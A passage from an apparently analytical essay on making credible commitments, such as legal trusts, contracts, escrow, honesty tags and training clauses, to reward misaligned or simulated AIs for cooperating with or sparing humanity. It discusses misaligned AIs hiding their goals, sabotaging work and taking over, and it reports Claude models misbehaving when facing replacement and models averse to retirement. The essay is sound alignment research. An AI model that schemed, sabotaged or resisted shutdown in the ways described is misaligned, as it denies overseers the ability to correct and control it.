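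OpenAI still needed alignment research when it failed to give its alignment team the promised resources, so the team's weak position seems more relevant than any change in the company's needs. Kahn's sources thought Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, was the only member with enough influence to win it a proper share of resources, and he had stopped coming to work months earlier. Employees who left also risked losing their equity if they criticised the company.

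Anthropic's promise to pause was more precise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched levels of AI capability with safeguards, and the company promised to stop developing and deploying models if the safeguards were not ready in time. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. An executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

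Anthropic's old policy had always included an exception, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace to a clause that originally covered only an extreme emergency. The second version widened it, so that Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic had let people believe that the promise was binding. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they preferred an honest retreat to a promise it would not keep. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

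Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, defends the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He never thought of the first policy as a commitment Anthropic could not revise, and he dislikes the idea that loosening such a policy is dishonourable in itself. He argues that rigid commitments help if their makers foresaw the future correctly, but otherwise can force people to do things that no longer make sense. He wants people to judge each change on its merits.

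This is reasonable for a safety policy covering technology that changes every few months, but it would be disastrous for the pledge, because giving away ten planets may never make sense to the survivors on its merits. They could also borrow Anthropic's argument about competitors and say that keeping their promise is pointless if few other civilizations are keeping theirs.

Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

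In November 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic paused because it judged that it should, and Wei Dai expects survivors to decide about the reward in much the same way. But Anthropic had critics to answer and may have given up little, since its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

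*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53%, with Apple lowest at 13% and OpenAI highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a company scored a point only if it had published evidence of compliance by the end of 2024, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The scores therefore measure publicly documented compliance, and the true rate may be higher.

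OpenAI's promises to state officials have more force. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. One requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by a coalition that opposed the restructuring, found a mixed record. The nonprofit's safety committee had twice formally asked for model delays, and its chair testified that nobody had resisted. But after ten months OpenAI had not yet appointed a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do within a year.

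Companies seem to word promises more cautiously when they can be punished for breaking them. California can fine OpenAI for violating its Frontier Governance Framework, and Not For Private Gain points out that this document is narrower than OpenAI's older, voluntary framework. For example, it leaves out the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also describes one framework for complying with the law and a separate safety policy that goes further in places. Humanity might likewise be willing to promise AIs much less if the pledge were enforceable.

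### What AI developers promised to AIs

Developers have also begun making promises about the AIs themselves. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. Its January 2026 guide to Claude's intended character repeats the promise about weights, with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete them. The guide adds that the company will try to preserve the weights beyond its own lifetime.

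The promise to keep model weights is the most relevant so far to an early misaligned AI, because nobody can later reward an AI that no longer exists. It is also easy to keep. Anthropic calls it a "small and low-cost first step", and the company has present reasons to take it. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hoped that a gentler retirement would make this less likely.

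Claude Opus 3, the model to which Greenblatt and Fish had offered money, was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026. In its interview, Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its reflections, and the company gave it a blog, with weekly essays for at least three months. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* adds that paying users could still talk to the model. This went beyond anything Anthropic had promised, and it declined to promise the same to other models. It had chosen a model that many users and employees loved, so the case is less encouraging for an AI whose goals people don't share than for one they like.

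Most retired models get much less. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, "retired" means that nobody can use the model through the company's service, though its weights may still be stored. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired, and that retiring them shows disrespect. Newer models object less, and she suspects this is because they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. If she is right, a model could know that Anthropic had kept its promise about the weights and still distrust the company.

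Outsiders have no public way to check that the weights still exist, and a stored model can't check because it isn't running. Anthropic's main promise also covers only the company's lifetime, which might be a few decades. An early misaligned AI that helped humans in return for a share of the universe would depend on whoever took over Anthropic's archives to keep its weights, and the record of what it was owed, until that share could be delivered.

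## Legal, financial and technical ways to make the pledge hold

An AI whose payment depends on whoever inherits a company's archives has good reason to want more than the company's word. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states fight wars when a settlement would spare both of them the losses. A state may know something about its own strength that its rival does not, and have a motive to lie about it. The two may want something they cannot divide. Or both may favor the same settlement, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

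*Making deals with early schemers* considers what could prevent a deal between humans and AIs, and treats trust as the main obstacle. A misaligned AI has a motive to hide its goals, but it might reveal them if humans could bind themselves not to exploit what it told them. Indivisible prizes are rare, because two sides can draw lots, with odds that match their chances of winning a fight. That leaves the commitment problem, in which each side must trust the other to keep its promises, but the level of trust an early misaligned AI requires may be quite low.

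The paper gives some illustrative odds. If the early AI helps, humans end up in control with 90% probability and a later AI with 10%. If it sabotages them, humans have a 50% chance, the later AI 49% and the early AI itself 1%. Suppose that humans and the early AI each care only about how much of the future they get, and let *r* be the chance that humans pay. Humans could give up as much as 44% of the future and still do as well as they would under sabotage, because 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. The AI should accept that offer if

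0.9 × 0.44 × *r* > 0.01,

which requires *r* to be above only about 2.5%. If *r* were 50%, the AI would settle for just over 2% of the future.

A merciful AI is harder to satisfy because it has already won. If it thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, doubling the reward to twenty planets lowers the chance of being rewarded that it needs from 10% to 5%. But humans can't keep raising the offer, because an implausibly generous promise gives the AI a reason to doubt it.

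### Letting AIs sue

The most direct remedy is to let AIs enforce their own bargains. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law pushes humans and advanced AIs towards conflict. Companies own their models, and if a model shares 40% of its owner's goals and the company could build one that shares 80%, the company will want to replace it. The model can foresee this, so it has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to disable the other.

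Threatening the AI with punishment would hardly help, because it already expects the company to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, because humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grow more capable, and because it benefits AIs only at humans' expense. They would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI could then trade a cancer cure for computing time and sue the buyer if he didn't provide it. Each trade would leave both sides better off, and violence would forfeit the gains from future trades.

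This works much less well for the pledge. Salib and Goldstein admit that courts could not enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. If the survivors broke the pledge, they could be sued, but they would also run the courts and write the laws. They might also have no future trade to protect, since an AI that has already earned its ten planets may have nothing more to sell.

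Even an early misaligned AI might not rely on its property rights. In an April 2026 analysis of obstacles to such deals, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research imagines that humans have wired money to an AI's account and given it the login details. Unless the AI spends the money immediately, it should doubt how much the money is worth. People defend one another's property partly because they fear losing their own, but a government could confiscate AIs' property without making any human fear for theirs. Many people may also think that AIs have no interests worth protecting. While trade with AIs is rare, few people would see what they would lose by ending it.

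### A foundation with trustees

Since AIs can't legally own anything yet, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose that people hold property for them. The AI company would donate to a foundation and earmark the donation for a particular AI. The foundation's trustees would have to further that AI's interests, as long as doing so was legal and didn't endanger humanity. The company would then train the AI on documents about the deal, so that copies of it working elsewhere would know what it had agreed to.

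The trustees keep most of the money invested until the world is stable and someone can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal. Then they and the AI decide how to spend it. They might buy computing time for the AI to work out what it wants, support a cause it likes, or launch self-replicating space probes.

The AI now has to trust the trustees, and a legal system that has never dealt with such a foundation, instead of the company, which would rather keep its money. *Making deals with early schemers* therefore recommends choosing trustees who care about the mission, and notes that the United States may not be the best place to set up the foundation.

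A trust set up in Delaware could in principle serve an AI in another branch. Delaware allows *purpose trusts*, which serve a purpose instead of a person and need not end after a fixed time, so a trust to make paperclips would need no beneficiary. An ordinary private trust needs a beneficiary who can go to court, and the old common-law rule against perpetuities limits its life to roughly that of somebody alive at the start, plus 21 years. Charitable trusts can last forever, but making paperclips is not a charitable purpose.

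Trusts can outlive their founders. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen and to pay out in full after 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, though both cities had drifted from his instructions about lending. Franklin's will divided the final payout between each city and its state government, so the cities had a selfish reason to preserve the money.

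Somebody must be able to enforce a purpose trust, and the founders must decide who can change it. These choices matter greatly for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust under Delaware law that elects directors to hold the company to its public mission. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped to draft the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, although the required majority grows over time.

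Morley and his co-authors call this a failsafe, and it is a reasonable one for a company trying out a new kind of governance. But outsiders can't easily tell how strong the trust is. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant that October. That left its directors with three of the six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie.

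Later that month, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to give a founder-owned company 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than the trust's directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust.

If a foundation for AIs copied this design, the people who owed the planets could change the terms of the debt, and the AI could not stop them. The founders could leave out the power to amend, but survivors could still change trust law. It might be more useful to give someone in the survivors' world a selfish reason to go to court, for example by letting an enforcer keep one planet in every ten.

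### Contracts with people the AI trusts

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested a method that requires nothing new from courts, which Cleo Nardo described in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* in June 2025. The company signs a contract with a person the AI trusts. That person agrees to recommend publicly that AIs work for the company, and the company agrees to pay the person if the AIs prove safe and useful and would spend the money acceptably. Because both parties have obligations, a court will treat the contract as valid.

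The person separately promises the AI to spend the payment as it asks, along with any damages they win if the company refuses to pay. No court would enforce this promise, so the AI has to choose people who will keep it anyway. Nardo expects it to make contracts with several people, preferably in different countries. The suggested names include Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt, Toby Ord and Wei Dai. Dai doubted that anyone today could bind people after superhuman AI arrived.

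Suppose the AI sees a 70% chance that the company pays, willingly or otherwise, and an 80% chance that each person passes the money on. On average, it would control 56% of the money. Using ten people instead of one doesn't change that average, but it makes the AI much less likely to lose everything to dishonesty. The extra people don't help if the company goes bankrupt or the government bans payments to AIs, because all ten contracts would fail together.

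One reader objected that an AI can't easily tell whether the company signed the contracts or faked the AI's surroundings. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem and had no clever solution. The problem should be smaller for an AI that moves freely around the internet, since a company would find it harder to fake a video call with Wei Dai than an email from him. But an AI with that much freedom is harder for humans to monitor.

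Other readers worried more about the humans. One thought prominent researchers should not feel obliged to a non-human entity, and feared that the promises would give a manipulative AI more ways to influence society. Another liked the idea but would pay nothing until the dangerous period was over, and thought perhaps three to five of the people on Nardo's list could do the whole job.

Nardo has come to believe that most of the credibility will come from "the promise-keeping tendencies of particular people", not from legal or cryptographic machinery. The experiments on promises mostly support this, since people kept their own word fairly reliably. But relying on particular people limits how far into the future the scheme can reach. Wei Dai might hand over the planets if he were still alive in a million years, but if he had left the task to his heirs, they would be keeping someone else's promise,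 and experimental results are mixed on whether people do that.

### Setting the money aside

In *escrow*, a neutral party holds the money and releases it when the agreed conditions are met, so the payer can't later decide to keep it. But as Forethought points out, nobody can put wealth into escrow before they have it, and hardly any of the wealth a surviving civilization would own exists yet.

What a sum set aside today could buy would depend on how people later distribute space:

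- If a government auctions stars, the money in escrow can bid for them. There is some precedent in the US auctions of radio spectrum, which people treated as a joke when somebody first seriously proposed them. The first one raised more than $600 million.
- If every citizen receives an equal share, old fortunes will become a tiny part of total wealth, and the escrow will buy very little. Donors would have to sign away future income instead, which common-law courts generally won't enforce when the income would come from an arrangement that doesn't exist yet.
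- If nobody can own or trade stars, no amount of money will buy one, though people might still bargain over how to vote on their use.

A *smart contract* replaces the escrow agent with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts* (Gans, 2019) shows that such programs can make new kinds of agreement feasible by making it cheaper to verify that someone has done what they agreed to do and by committing payments in advance. An AI might like that no company or judge could easily stop the payment.

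However, the program can act only on what the ledger records. Somebody has to report whether the AI behaved well, and the AI must trust that reporter much as it would have trusted an escrow agent. If the AI's developer can read its memory, the AI can't keep the key to its wallet secret. A ledger entry transfers ownership of a planet only if the survivors' society recognises it as a title.

Smart contracts also have bugs, and AIs are good at finding them. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, Schneier reports on research that tested AI agents against 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. He thinks a human process is a security feature. An AI that could take over the world could probably empty the account without earning the money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) warns that such access gives AIs new ways to do harm, which is especially worrying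 if the AI holding the wallet is known to be misaligned.

Shares in an AI company avoid part of escrow's problem because their value could grow with AI. In 2025, Finnveden roughly estimated what would happen if a leading company promised 10% of its equity for possible payments to AIs. He started with a difficult scenario in which AIs often develop unintended goals, hide them, and have about a 50% chance of taking over.

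He put the chance that the promise would change a given AI's mind at 15%. He halved this because there will be several AIs, and once some of them are helping, the others add less. He thought that cooperation would lower the chance of takeover by about 17 percentage points. About seven of these came from AIs confessing that they were misaligned, which he gave a one-in-three chance of convincing people, and ten from work such as monitoring other AIs. He then multiplied by 20%, because the world may not be so difficult, and by 55%, because people might discover the misalignment anyway:

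0.15 × 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.2 × 0.55 ≈ 0.0014.

That is a reduction of 0.14 percentage points, or a little under 1% of the total risk of takeover, which Finnveden put at about 20%. He warned against taking the numbers at face value. A benefit of this size could still be worthwhile, because the company would hand over shares only if AIs had earned them. But he estimated how much the promise would reduce the risk, not how likely a merciful AI would be to get ten planets. The shares could also become worthless to the AI if the company failed, a government seized it, or the law never let an AI sell them.

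### Who can promise planets

In Pan's analysis, a deal requires both sides to gain from it and each to find the other credible. These factors roughly multiply, so there is no deal if any of them is zero, but a generous offer can make up for weak credibility. Pan thinks people have concentrated too much on credibility and neglected whether the humans negotiating have anything suitable to offer.

The people making the pledge often lack the authority to do so. Redwood Research can't promise one of Anthropic's models things that only Anthropic controls, and Anthropic can't promise things that belong to humanity. Future humanity might gladly pay, but it doesn't exist yet, so it can't negotiate. The people alive today have no recognised power to commit the far future's resources either, and many of them don't believe the danger is serious enough to justify paying. One of Pan's readers added that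 a government that did take the danger seriously would strongly disapprove of private individuals negotiating with AIs they knew to be misaligned.

This is a strong objection to promising an AI half the universe, but a much weaker one to promising it ten planets. A few sympathisers could give ten planets from their own share if the law allowed it, though a company can't guarantee that the law will.

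A government would have trouble guaranteeing the pledge because legislatures usually can't bind their successors. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that acts of Parliament that try to limit later Parliaments do not bind them. The US Congress can likewise repeal its own laws. But a state can make a promise expensive to break. In the 1980s, American regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress then changed the rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to do this but that the government had to pay for breaking its contracts. An AI could not collect in the same way, because the institutions relied on having contracts and being able to sue, which an AI can't do.

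Constitutions can go further. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish its core principles, including human dignity and democracy. But it also provides that it will cease to apply on the day the German people freely adopt another constitution. A clause protecting payments to AIs could probably survive several changes of government, but it is unlikely to last a million years.

Pan also describes commitment problems that aren't specific to AI. The people who made a promise may lose power, or their incentives may change, and when the stakes are high enough, no penalty outweighs the gain from cheating. Pan therefore favours deals in which humans pay soon, can't take the payment back, and can show the AI that they have paid. This is good advice for deals with an early misaligned AI that wants computing time, but it doesn't help with the pledge. If an AI takes over, the humans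 have nothing left to pay it with, and if none does, they can't yet know what they owe.

### Keeping the evidence

Humans who can't yet reward an early misaligned AI can at least preserve its weights and a record of its instructions, conversations and actions, which their successors would need in order to reward it. Investigators with better tools for reading an AI's motives could later find out whether it had sabotaged its work, held back useful ideas or attacked the AI company. Stastny and colleagues would even let the parties leave the exact terms to a future superhuman AI, which would work out what an ideal negotiation would have produced.

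In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden suggests a broader promise. If an AI does something it reasonably believes will help humans and harm its own interests, and the humans later learn of it, they will try to share enough of the benefit that the AI doesn't regret having helped. The AI need not negotiate beforehand or reveal that it is misaligned. It also need not worry much about help that nobody noticed at the time, since Finnveden expects aligned superintelligences to be extremely good at investigating the past.

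The AI still has to trust whoever keeps the archive and whoever opens it. The archive doesn't help an AI that wants its reward now, and an AI that has secretly committed sabotage might not want such detailed records kept. Storing a dangerous AI's weights also creates a risk that someone will steal them.

The pledge needs different records, showing exactly what people offered, how much they valued being spared and how likely they thought they were to lose. These records would also help the survivors build convincing simulations of the early twenty-first century. But no archive in their world could record what an AI did in another branch, so they would have to infer what such AIs did and wanted.

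### Reserved tags for honest statements

An AI that has met many fake offers needs a way to recognise a real one. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that a company reserve a pair of tags and never intentionally deceive a model in any statement between them. Only a few administrators could use the tags. Filters would remove them from customers' messages and from the company's other internal tools, and the company would train its models not to be fooled by near copies. It would log every authorised use, and a compliance officer would publish a quarterly report.

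The draft allows two exceptions. The text models first learn from may contain the tags next to falsehoods, because models should see what people wrote about the policy. The company may also put false statements inside the tags to test a model that has to withstand any possible input, but only after training it not to rely on the tags. Outside the tags, researchers could keep inventing situations to see how models behave, but they could not make a deceptive offer of cooperation to a model that didn't know about the policy.

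Finnveden knows of no cryptographic signature scheme that a language model could check within its own computation, though a signature might seem more secure than a tag. The model would need an outside tool and would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. He finds it somewhat reassuring that an AI humans can deceive about everything is probably not very dangerous, and that an AI able to see through deception can also recognise an honest offer.

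Forethought's draft says a real policy should settle how the company could change it and which parts the company would hold to most firmly, but the draft itself does not. It also offers only a "broad statement of intent" to compensate AIs that suffer harm by helping. Even an honest promise may not be kept, since a director may sincerely write between the tags that humanity will pay and her successors may still keep the planets.

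The tags create a problem for Matolcsi's test, which depends on deceiving an AI about its world. Suppose a company tells a model, between the tags, that it is running in a data centre in Oregon. If decent survivors would never put a false statement between those tags, a real AI that reads the message can conclude that it is not in a simulation and has no reward to lose. The survivors could prevent this only by breaking the policy and repeating the statement in a simulation, where it would be false. It would be safer to reserve the tags for statements that are true in both the real world and the simulation, such as the terms of the pledge.

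Pan's account of how an AI could trust an offer has a similar effect. An AI that is good at AI research would know how hard various kinds of evidence are to fake. Pan thinks it should set aside the possibility that its whole world is an illusion, because it could then do little to improve its position. But under Matolcsi's scheme, a simulated AI could improve its position a great deal by sparing people. An AI that followed Pan's reasoning might therefore trust a deal with its developers and never consider the ten planets.

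### Writing the pledge into the principles of aligned AIs

If alignment succeeds, aligned AIs may well do most of the surviving civilization's work, including the work of its courts. A developer that already trains its models on written principles could add a clause saying that, once the danger is over, AIs that spared humans should receive what humans promised them. Those models would help train their successors on the same principles. Eventually a distant successor would run the simulations and set aside the planets as part of its ordinary duties, and no one would need to sue to enforce the pledge.

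Forethought discusses a similar device for agreements between great powers, in which each side gives AI systems the authority to enforce the terms, even against the side that built them. Its weakness is that each side must somehow verify what the other's systems would do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that if AIs could make much firmer commitments than people can, they could avoid some of the arms races and missed deals that occur in human diplomacy.

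The training clause is most likely to work in the branches where the survivors need it, because the reward falls due only where alignment succeeded, and there training gave AIs roughly the values their makers intended. So a misaligned AI shouldn't doubt the clause just because it probably went through the same training, clause included, and came out with other goals. A foundation or a contract lacks this advantage, since courts can collapse even where alignment succeeds.

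If the survivors would, on reflection, want to keep the planets, an aligned AI will help them do so, and the clause is only a reminder. To bind the survivors, the AIs would have to hand over the planets even when the people they serve would, after careful thought, prefer them not to. That would require deliberately building the AIs to be slightly misaligned.

The charge of locking in today's values applies here. Forethought's essay on early agreements raises the concern that people will make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. Most societies don't let children sign long-term employment contracts, because children don't fully understand what they would be giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with inflation and had no experience of shares, and they sold their vouchers almost at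 once for very little. People in the 2020s who make agreements about planets may have a similarly poor understanding of what they are giving away.

One of Forethought's remedies is to limit how much anyone can commit. A limit would deal with most of the worry about the pledge. If the pledge covered one part in ten million of what the survivors own, they could use the rest according to their own values.

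The objection that the method is dangerous whatever the amount is harder to answer. If developers can write one clause that no later generation can remove, they can write others, and somebody will want to use the technique to preserve a religion or a ruling family. An AI that resists correction about ten planets might also resist it about something more important. An irrevocable clause therefore seems a bad idea, even if it would make the pledge more credible.

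A weaker clause could still help a lot. The AIs would prepare to pay by default and raise the matter on a fixed date. People could cancel the payment, but only by an open vote, with a large majority and published reasons. Until they did, the AIs would help anyone who wanted to pay from their own share. The survivors would remain in charge, so the AIs would not have to be misaligned, and the survivors could cancel if the pledge turned out to encourage extortion. But they would have to decide openly to break the promise, and could no longer break it simply by never getting round to the simulations.

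Such a clause is more likely than a statute or a trust to outlast the present legal order, because AIs could copy it from one generation to the next after every existing state had disappeared. But an editor could also delete it within a few years, when revising the principles, and a sentence about rewarding AIs in other branches would be an obvious candidate. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after less than three years, even though that promise concerned a danger the company still faced. The clause is therefore probably most at risk in the early years, before there are aligned AIs that would notice it was missing and ask why.

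### Which devices reach which AI

These devices were mostly proposed with early misaligned AIs in mind. A simulated AI can use some of them once the simulators reveal themselves, but it has to decide whether to spare people before then. An AI in another branch can't sue, appoint an agent or check whether anyone kept the pledge. Any device that works for it has to rely on people or AIs in the survivors' own world.

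| Device | Early misaligned AI | Simulated AI | AI in another branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to own property and sue | Works while lawmakers and courts respect them | Only after the simulators reveal themselves | Does not work |
| Foundation with trustees | Works if the trustees are loyal and the law lets them act | Could press the survivors to run the test and pay | Possible as a purpose trust, if somebody else enforces it |
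| Contracts with named people | Works while those people live and keep their word | Weak, since the AI can't choose the people | Weak, for the same reason |
| Escrow and smart contracts | Work for money that exists today | Could help to fund payment if planets are for sale | Could fund payment, but nobody can report what the AI did |
| Company shares | Work if the company lasts and the AI can use the proceeds | Could help to fund payment | Could help to fund payment |
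| Statute or constitutional clause | Works until a later government changes it | Could protect the survivors' freedom to pay | Could protect the survivors' freedom to pay |
| Saved weights and records | Work well if the archive survives | Preserve the terms of the pledge | Preserve the terms, but not what the AI did |
| Honesty tags | Help it to recognise a real offer | Safe only for statements that are also true in the simulation | Show that the offer was sincere, not that anyone paid |
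| Principles of aligned AIs | Work if later developers keep the clause | Work on the same condition | Work on the same condition, though the AI can't check |
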